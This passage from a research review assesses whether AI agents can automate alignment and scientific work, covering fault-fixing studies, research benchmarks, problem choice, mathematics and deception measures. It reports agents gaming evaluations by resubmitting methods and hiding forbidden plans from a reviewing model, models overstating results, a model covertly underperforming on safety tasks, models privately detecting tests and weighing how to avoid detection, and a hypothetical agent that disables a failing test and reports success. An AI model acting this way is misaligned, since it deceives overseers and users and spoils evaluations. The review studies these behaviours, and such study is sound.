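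Anthropic's summary goes too far in describing the fixes as leaving the models' general capabilities intact. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced a model's score in college-level knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but this check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues say the check only rules out a collapse.

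#### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test or improve their ideas, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts per fault. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. If the researchers had been able to run their ideas even once, they might have seen the problems and fixed them.

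For deception, Anthropic's summary compares agents, which closed 85 per cent of the gap, with people, who closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average result of several complete searches, while the human figure is the average of six people's untested proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The central idea of both methods was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. Before this training, the model would say that Canberra was the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but might say something else if the user offered a tip for an answer they liked better. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting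 everything.

Chen and colleagues reasonably use the comparison only to support their division of labour. The comparison cannot show that agents are better researchers than people, and the people who took part may not have been the strongest in the field.

#### Starting from human ideas

The researchers also ran 30 searches in which the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, and 30 in which they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. In the trial with five different human ideas, the result did not improve either. The agents began that trial with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they then mostly used a single family of methods.

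This does not show that the agents could do without human ideas, because they had all read the same survey of human research. In a single trial on flattery, agents without the survey closed 21 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 per cent for agents with it. The known methods may have been good enough that one more human suggestion added little.

Two further searches also pushed agents away from familiar methods by letting them test an idea only if another model judged it surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the new method did much better at preventing power-seeking but worse at preventing flattery.

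#### Cheating

A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In two thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and the researchers used none of them as a final result.

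The rate covers only cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because the agents still tended to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

#### A production model

In the most ambitious test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent in an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

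This is a much better result than the 0.5-point gain on a production model in April, although the tasks were different. But the agent was trying to improve its score in the same kind of audit the researchers used to judge it. Anthropic's own training also has to deal with many faults outside the ten, so Chen and colleagues do not extend the result to alignment in general. They also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

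### Choosing the next experiment

Both Anthropic studies tested having ideas, writing code and interpreting results together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated judgement from programming by dividing the work between two AI systems. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same in every trial, wrote the code and reported the results. The eight tasks came from general AI research and included choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful graphics chip.

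Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and within the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 across the tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

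Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of speeding up. Recent models have therefore improved mostly at reaching a given result with fewer or better-chosen experiments.

The models still had weaknesses. The strongest human experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and tended to bundle several training runs together, whereas the experts changed one thing at a time.

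More thinking may help with this. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It used computing about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval includes no improvement. If the effect is real, the model did better by working more like Semmelweis, stating explicitly what it expected so that each result could contradict it.

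The models also did worse when they couldn't see a score. In alternative versions of four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that their work would be scored but not how, so the models had to build their own measures. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

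Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature to look for original ideas. It found none with an entirely new component, and most of the better ones combined known techniques. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known techniques, 20 per cent followed an existing recipe and 8 per cent modified one. The tasks apparently rewarded skilful combination, so they are a poor test of whether a model can invent something when it has to.

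### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI tested more directly whether a model can invent a technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model has to discover a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the model has never seen. The researchers' technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

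The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique.

The agents had a measurable target here, as in the Anthropic studies, so the lack of a score does not explain their failure. But the comparison is hard because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded, and many human teams that try to improve training never find anything as good. It also covers only one technique, and agents that failed to match this one might match another or find a useful one that nobody thought to compare them with.

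### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 without using a fixed score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

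They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The authors also said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own.

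The agents went wrong when they tested those hypotheses. They started with the most ambitious one, tried it on a small, hand-picked or artificial data set, saw no effect and dropped it. On the question about personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the question about tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

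The agents treated weak experiments as decisive. Hempel's logic of testing helps explain the mistake. Failing to find a predicted effect refutes a hypothesis only if the experiment was good enough to detect that effect, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

The agents also used criticism poorly. Each could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

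Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data. The agents tended to give up attractive claims in favour of negative results. This was honest, but often premature because the experiments were so weak.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. No human researcher tried to answer either question in six days, so it is hard to say how badly the agents did by comparison. However, the reviewers' main complaints concerned basic problems such as unjustified conclusions, and a second trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

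### A fixed frame and an open one

The agents were strongest when people had already supplied the question, the measure of success and known methods to combine. They then searched faster and more cheaply than people, and sometimes better. They did worse when they had to judge what would count as an answer. Epoch AI's test is a partial exception, since its agents had a target and still fell far short of it. A fixed score may be enough only when a good solution can be built from published methods, without inventing a new one.

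The evidence for this reading is uneven, because the tests differed in other ways besides how open-ended they were. The agents that wrote the rejected papers used Claude Opus 4.8, whose multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal put it slightly behind the best experts even with a fixed score. A newer model might do better on open questions too. The tasks with the hidden score provide the cleanest comparison, since little changed except what the model could see, but there were only four.

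This reading would change if agents using current models answered several unpublished questions well enough for experts to accept the papers, preferably without knowing who wrote them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study of the two rejected papers, announces plans to repeat such tests regularly. The reading would also change if a model matched a recent human technique that was absent from its training data. The case for strong search would weaken if the methods from August stopped working once developers trained the models further.

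New failures would be harder to interpret than new successes. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Testers would have to rule out such behaviour before treating an agent's failure as evidence that it cannot do the task.

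## Whether AI can choose the problems

In all five studies, people assigned the agents a problem. Nobody asked an agent whether flattery deserved more attention than deception, or whether it should work on something else.

According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), scientists choosing a problem weigh how much the answer would matter to theory, whether available methods can find it, who needs it, and what it would cost. The paper's example is the search for a solid material that could replace the liquid in a battery. The program MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property a researcher asks for, but the researcher still has to decide whether to ask for one that ions pass through quickly, one that stays stable next to the electrodes, or one that a factory could make in bulk. The right choice depends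 on what currently limits batteries and on what the laboratory can test.

A program can score well and still produce little that anyone wants. GNoME, another program for finding materials, proposed 2.2 million crystal structures that a computer model predicted to be stable. Two materials scientists assessed whether its proposals were new, useful and possible to make. The overwhelming majority failed on at least one count, according to Bisht and colleagues.

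Judging whether a problem is solvable also takes knowledge that scientists rarely publish, such as which approaches people have tried and dropped. In 2016, chemists trained a model on records of failed attempts to make certain crystals, and the model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new ones. AI companies could give AI systems this kind of knowledge for alignment research, because research agents leave a record of every attempt.

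### A score for choosing scores

A company can use scores to rank attempts at one problem, but not to judge whether the problem was worth attempting. If one agent closes 80 per cent of the gap on flattery and another closes 40 per cent of the gap on deception, the company cannot tell from those figures which result matters more.

One reply is that a higher-level score could compare the problems themselves. For example, a company could estimate

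value per dollar = (chance of success × benefit of success) ÷ cost.

Suppose a project on flattery has a 60 per cent chance of success, a benefit of 10 units and a cost of $2 million, while a project on preventing sabotage has a 5 per cent chance, a benefit of 1,000 units and a cost of $10 million. The flattery project has an expected benefit of 3 units per million dollars and the sabotage project 5, so the company should choose the sabotage project. If the company had estimated the benefit of preventing sabotage at 500 units, the expected benefit would be only 2.5 units per million dollars, and it should choose the flattery project.

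A machine could learn to estimate two of the three quantities, cost and the chance of success, from past projects whose costs and outcomes are known. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether an intervention will work before anyone runs it. The benefit is harder to estimate because no record gives a value for preventing sabotage. Someone has to choose a measurable proxy, and in science the obvious one is citations.

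*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, gives a reason to distrust AI's choice of problems. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

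The papers that used AI also covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. A topic's earlier impact and its funding had almost no bearing on where they used it.

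The drop of 4.63 per cent is small, and it measures a change in a distance, not the share of topics that scientists abandoned. Hao and colleagues cannot show that AI caused it. Most of the papers used methods older than large language models, and people chose all the problems. But the finding shows that citations can reward individual scientists while the field becomes narrower. A system that ranked problems by predicted citations could predict every paper's citations correctly and still send everyone to the same few topics. Its designers could add a bonus for breadth, but they would have to decide how many citations a neglected topic is worth.

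Another approach is to ask language models directly which problems are important. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), models from four families compare unsolved problems two at a time, and a statistical model combines their judgements into a ranking of 1,273 problems. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Its definition of importance includes a problem's fame, so the ranking partly reflects what mathematicians already think. Somebody also had to write that definition and decide how much weight to give each family of models.

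People don't have a final score either. A scientist defending a choice of problem eventually has to appeal to judgement, and an AI system might have good judgement too. The argument about scores therefore shows that the choice requires something besides a score, but not that a person must make it. Bisht and colleagues suggest training AI systems on public reviews of research proposals, because reviewers write them before anyone knows the results. Such a system might learn what reviewers value, including their dislike of unusual ideas.

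### The hypothesis hivemind

If AI systems had different tastes, a field could guard against one system's blind spots by consulting several. Bisht and colleagues tested whether tastes differed among twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers from a workshop on AI in materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to infer the hypothesis they tested. In the other, it read the whole paper and had to propose a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which gave 12 × 102 × 10 × 2 = 24,480 hypotheses. Another program converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

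Bisht and colleagues expected the models to agree on the first task because it has a right answer. Hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.77 for materials science and 0.81 for biology. The researchers expected much more variety in the second task, but the new hypotheses were also alike.

| New hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
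| Same paper, two models from one provider | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained, using a measure called the Vendi score. It starts from a table of the similarities between all the hypotheses, divides every entry by the number of hypotheses, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which are numbers that add up to 1 and show how far the set varies in separate directions. The score is

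V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

If every pair among ten hypotheses has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9s)/10 and the other nine are (1 − s)/10. Ten identical hypotheses (s = 1) score 1, and ten unrelated ones (s = 0) score 10. With s = 0.64, the score is about 3.8.

Using ten models instead of one added only about half a distinct idea to a set of ten hypotheses. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas on average, and one hypothesis from each of ten models counted as 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers counted as 6.5, which is a more realistic maximum than 10. For biology, the three figures were 2.6, 3.1 and 7.4.

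The instructions may have caused some of this agreement. They were to give a single hypothesis that followed logically from the paper and filled a gap identified in it, and many papers include a statement of their own gaps. The measure may also miss disagreement, since a hypothesis that an additive speeds up ions uses nearly the same words as a hypothesis that it slows them down. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers people prefer reduces variety, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

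The experiment also had no human group, so it is unclear whether ten scientists reading the same paper would have had more varied ideas. In a small comparison by Chen and colleagues, a language model rated the novelty of the agents' best ordinary methods at 39 out of 100 for flattery and 42 for power-seeking, and that of the human ideas at 36 and 41. When the searches allowed only surprising ideas, the agents' ratings rose to 64 and 66. AI systems may be able to produce less familiar ideas when asked, although these ratings cover only two faults and come from a model that may favor the same kinds of ideas as the agents.

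Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased too, but point out that scientists correct one another through replication and criticism. This works only if they don't all have the same blind spots. An alignment team that asked several AI systems which faults to study might therefore mistake agreement caused by similar training for independent confirmation.

### Searching more of the possibilities

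A group led by the cosmologist Raul Jimenez expects AI to make science broader (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*). Many fields have far more possible models than anyone can examine, such as families of theories of gravity or the many ways genes might interact. Scientists use intuition to pick a promising few and leave the rest unexplored. A team of AI agents could propose models, criticise them, test them against data and suggest experiments to distinguish between those that remain.

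Their example is Denario, a system of cooperating agents that some of them helped to build. Its users asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect called a ghost, and it found those symmetries without help.

This is compatible with the hivemind experiment. A language model asked for one idea may give the most familiar one, but a system that tests thousands of candidates against data will also reach unfamiliar ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise describe AI as a tool for searching large sets of combinations, and think it helps more with design than with generating questions.

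But Denario's users had already chosen the question and the family of theories. Jimenez and colleagues accept that people must still frame the meaningful questions and recognise which results matter. They say AI is superb at exploring "the adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase for what existing knowledge already puts within reach, while scientists at their best create new possibilities. They also warn that research will become more uniform if many groups consult the same models, especially if funders assess proposals with AI that favours those resembling past work.

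Jimenez and colleagues are therefore arguing for AI-led search within a frame, and Bisht and colleagues also want scientists to use AI as a collaborator. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of science consists of such search. Jimenez and colleagues think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers only extend or recombine existing ideas. If so, AI could do most of what scientists now do while people still choose the problems.

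### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows what can happen when machines become very good at solving problems that people have chosen. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that its model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results solve the whole problem and that 90 concern problems on the ProofAtlas list. On 20 November, with help from unreleased Claude models, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

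People had posed these problems, and others had often prepared them. Many of the problems that AI systems solved earlier came from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each. People also still judge how much a result matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that, for its benchmark of unsolved problems, the organisation relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort results by significance.

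In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), who also signed their declaration, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists agree that AI can now solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying these until students could learn them. An AI company can now announce a solution before anyone has identified the ideas in it.

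If they are right, solved problems stopped being a good proxy for understanding once people no longer had to do the solving. Google Flu Trends failed for much the same reason, since searches about flu tracked illness only until Google changed its search engine.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that mathematics is valuable for the understanding it gives, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take a whole community. This is a good answer to the fear that people will never understand AI proofs, but it does not address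 who will think of the next problems.

The declaration warns that people may lose the ability to ask new questions, which they used to learn through years of work on hard problems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao compares using good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He worries that mathematicians may stop sharing their most promising ideas, because a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines, but does not predict, a future in which AI is better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway.

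Good problems will become scarce only if AI systems can solve them but not pose them, and the events of 2026 are weak evidence about whether they can do both. Companies chose well-known problems whose solutions would impress people, and a model given a list of 4,000 problems is not being asked to invent one. A fairer test would mix problems posed by AI with problems posed by mathematicians, hide who wrote which, and compare how much new work each set had led to after a few years.

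Solving a problem has more value in itself in alignment than in mathematics, because a fix for deception is useful even if nobody understands why it works. But mathematicians know what their famous problems are, while the most dangerous fault of the next AI model may not be on anyone's list.

### Faults that nobody has seen

Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because researchers had studied them widely and a released model could plausibly have them. The choice was sensible for an experiment that needed benchmarks, but it favours faults people already know how to measure, much as scientists who use AI favour topics with plenty of data. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest, and eventually assume it does not matter.

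Some faults escape measurement because they are rare. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million. A benchmark of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. If a fault has probability p per conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so testers would need about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this one. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. An agent that tries to raise the benchmark score would have no reason to work on the fault, because the score would almost always be perfect already. Chen and colleagues therefore want methods that estimate very small probabilities accurately enough for agents to reduce them.

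Other faults are new. Chen and colleagues also propose that, once somebody has found a few examples of such a fault, an AI system could help turn them into a test. The test would have to provoke the behaviour reliably and be hard for the model to recognise. Such help would shorten the time between discovering a fault and working on it, but somebody would still have to discover the fault first.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict faults before researchers find them. It would learn to predict the faults of generation N + 1 from what developers knew at generation N, including the planned training, the models' capabilities and the faults seen so far. Researchers could then use its predictions to identify risky training data before anyone used them and to decide which tests to build first.

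### How to test a forecaster

Developers could test such a forecaster on models they have already released. For example, they could describe the training planned for Claude Opus 4.5 and see whether the forecaster identified the data set that taught the model to recognise tests. The forecaster's training data would have to predate that model's release, since it might otherwise include descriptions of the fault.

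It would give each possible fault a probability, and developers could grade these with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the fault appeared and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten possible faults appear. A forecaster that gave all ten a probability of 20 per cent scores 0.16, and one that gave 70 per cent to the two real faults and 10 per cent to the others scores 0.026. The forecaster should also have to beat the simple rule that the next model will have the same faults as the last one, just as Google's flu estimates should have beaten the CDC's latest figure.

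Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which faults appeared, because the records contain only the faults that people noticed. The forecaster would lose points for correctly predicting a fault that nobody had looked for, and with enough training it would learn to predict what researchers find instead of what models do. Developers could reduce this problem by testing the new model for every fault the forecaster rates as likely and for a random selection of those it rates as unlikely. The forecaster would also have to describe each fault precisely in advance, because a vague prediction such as "the model will sometimes mislead users" would come true for almost any model.

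A correct warning may also look like a false alarm. If developers remove the data that the forecaster called risky and the fault never appears, they will not know whether the removal prevented it. They could find out by training two small models, one with the data and one without, though some faults may appear only in large models.

Even an accurate forecaster would not by itself determine which problems to work on. If it put the probability of flattery at 90 per cent and of sabotage at 1 per cent, developers would still have to decide how much worse sabotage would be.

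The method is weakest for a fault that depends on an ability no earlier model had. For example, a model must be able to tell a test from real use before it can behave well only in tests, so the records of models without that ability contain no examples of this fault. Developers could test the forecaster on such faults by training it only on model generations from before a fault first appeared, then checking whether it predicts that first appearance. But there have been few such cases, so a forecaster could get most of them right by luck.

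## Whether AI can supply the concepts and measures

A forecaster can only rank faults that somebody has described. If the next model has a fault that nobody has described, someone first has to form a concept of it and then find a way to measure it. An AI that predicts well may be unable to do either.

### Kepler and Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it did not explain why the orbits had this shape, and astronomers could not use it for anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later supplied the missing concept, a force of attraction between any two bodies:

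F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton could use this law and his laws of motion to derive Kepler's ellipses and explain the tides.

Some philosophers of science argue that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, makes it easier to get the first kind of result without the second. In a physicist's equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as friction. A network's parameters usually stand for nothing in particular, because training adjusts them only to reduce error. Scientists decide what the inputs and outputs mean, but they must separately find out which features of the data the network relies on.

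Particle physicists can test whether a neural network relies on a particular quantity, such as the mass of a particle that has decayed, by removing all information about it from the data and seeing whether the network does worse. This works only for quantities they can already name. If a network picked out an unexpected kind of event that no existing concept could explain, they would not know what to remove. Developing the missing concept could take a long time, as it did for Michael Faraday, who spent about two decades developing his concept of magnetic lines of force.

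Part of the argument was that networks could not describe in words what they had found. This part is weaker now that language models can attempt such descriptions, though somebody still has to check that they are correct. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* argues that whether such networks help us understand the world depends on what we mean by understanding and on how people use them.

### A network that learned orbits without gravity

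Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a neural network a task like Kepler's. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a small number of true forces as examples and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law of gravity the predictions implied, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did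 not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what a network may learn instead. They trained networks to predict the next move and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all their initial training rewarded.

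Researchers can change this result by building the network differently. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and that the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. They gave their own network continuous positions and added noise to its training data so that it learned to recover from small errors. They also limited how many earlier positions it could use. Their problem was simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

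When the network could see 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly. When it could see only two, it represented the force almost exactly. Elementary mechanics shows why. If a planet is at r₁ and then, a short time Δt later, at r₂, its next position is approximately

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only r₁ and r₂ has to work out a, or something equivalent, to predict r₃.

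A network can therefore arrive at Newton's concept if its designers assume that the immediate past is enough to determine what happens next. In Pietsch's terms, this assumption is internal theory because it concerns how causes work, though it is so general that it contains nothing about gravity.

But the network with the longer memory predicted better, because noise affected it less. A laboratory that chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues also admit that they found the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for.

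### Psychological theories written by a machine

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system of AI agents that writes its theories as short programs people can read. The system studied three classic problems in psychology. In one, people see two sequences of coin tosses and choose the one that looks more random. Auto-Psych starts with theories from the literature and selects the pairs of sequences on which they disagree most. It then recruits people online to judge these pairs. One agent looks for patterns in the answers that the best theory misses, and others write new theories to account for them.

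The researchers judged each theory by the probability it assigned to held-out answers. A theory that assigns an 80 per cent chance to the sequence a person chose scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 for that answer. A theory that assigns it 50 per cent scores −0.69, which is worse.

On all three problems, the system found theories that predicted people's answers better than the published theories did. For a problem about how people interpret ambiguous descriptions, the researchers announced their analysis plan in advance and then ran a further experiment with 1,108 participants. Two of the system's three best theories clearly beat the best theory it had started from, and the third did not.

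They also tested the system on artificial answers generated by theories they had hidden from it. Some of these theories were deliberately strange, such as one in which sequences with more heads look more random. The system usually came close to the hidden theory, so it can do more than repeat the literature.

Its best theory of randomness compares how often a sequence switches between heads and tails with each person's own ideal rate, and adds penalties for long streaks and for unequal numbers of heads and tails. Psychologists had used most of these ideas since the 1970s. The theory has 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, while the published theories have at most seven. The researchers could remove some parts without making its predictions worse, but most of the added complexity improved them.

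Auto-Psych is good evidence that a machine can propose, test and revise theories that people can read, but weaker evidence that it can form new concepts, because the winning theories mostly recombine or adjust existing ones. The system also keeps whichever theory predicts best, a rule that would have favoured Kepler in the planetary experiment. Prystawski and colleagues accept that its theories may not give psychologists a satisfying explanation.

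### Three measures of deception

In alignment research, a poor concept leads to a poor measure. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding agent deceives its users. It could use any of these measures:

- Ask the agent a question plainly, ask it again while offering a reward for a different answer, and count how often the answer changes.
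- Compare the agent's reports with a record of what it did, and count how often a reader would come away with a false belief.
- Examine the agent's internal activity for signs that it means to hide something.

Suppose the agent cannot repair a program, so it switches off the one test that keeps failing and reports that all active tests pass. The report is true, and the agent repeats it under pressure, so it passes on the first measure. It fails on the second because the user will think the program works. On the third, it should fail if it left out the disabled test to hide its failure, but pass if it had lost track of what it had done.

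Measures based on a model's words can also disagree in practice with measures based on its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

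Anthropic applied the method to a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The translations showed signs that the model suspected a test 16 per cent of the time, although it never said so, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. The 16 per cent is not a rate of deception, because keeping a suspicion to oneself is not lying. Claude Mythos Preview came closer to deception when it cheated on a training task, because the translations suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection.

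When the measures disagree, collecting more results from them does not show which one is right. The team has to decide what it means by deception, and that depends on why it is asking. A customer wants to know whether she can rely on the agent's reports, and a careless agent may harm her as much as a cunning one, so the second measure suits her better. A team worried about scheming cares more about whether the agent intends to hide something, so the third measure suits that team better, provided that it works.

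Researchers can test the translations by building a model with a hidden motive they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have such a motive, then had AI auditors try to discover it without seeing the training data. Auditors with the translations succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. This is evidence that the translations help, but a motive that researchers implant may look different from one that develops unnoticed. The translations also contain errors, such as quoting phrases that were not in the conversation, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods.

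### Why measures count as conceptual work

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three types, and puts choosing a measure in a different type from using it. Empirical research means designing and running experiments for a given aim, such as finding the training method that most reduces a deception score. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular system behave better, for instance by searching its training data for examples that teach concealment.

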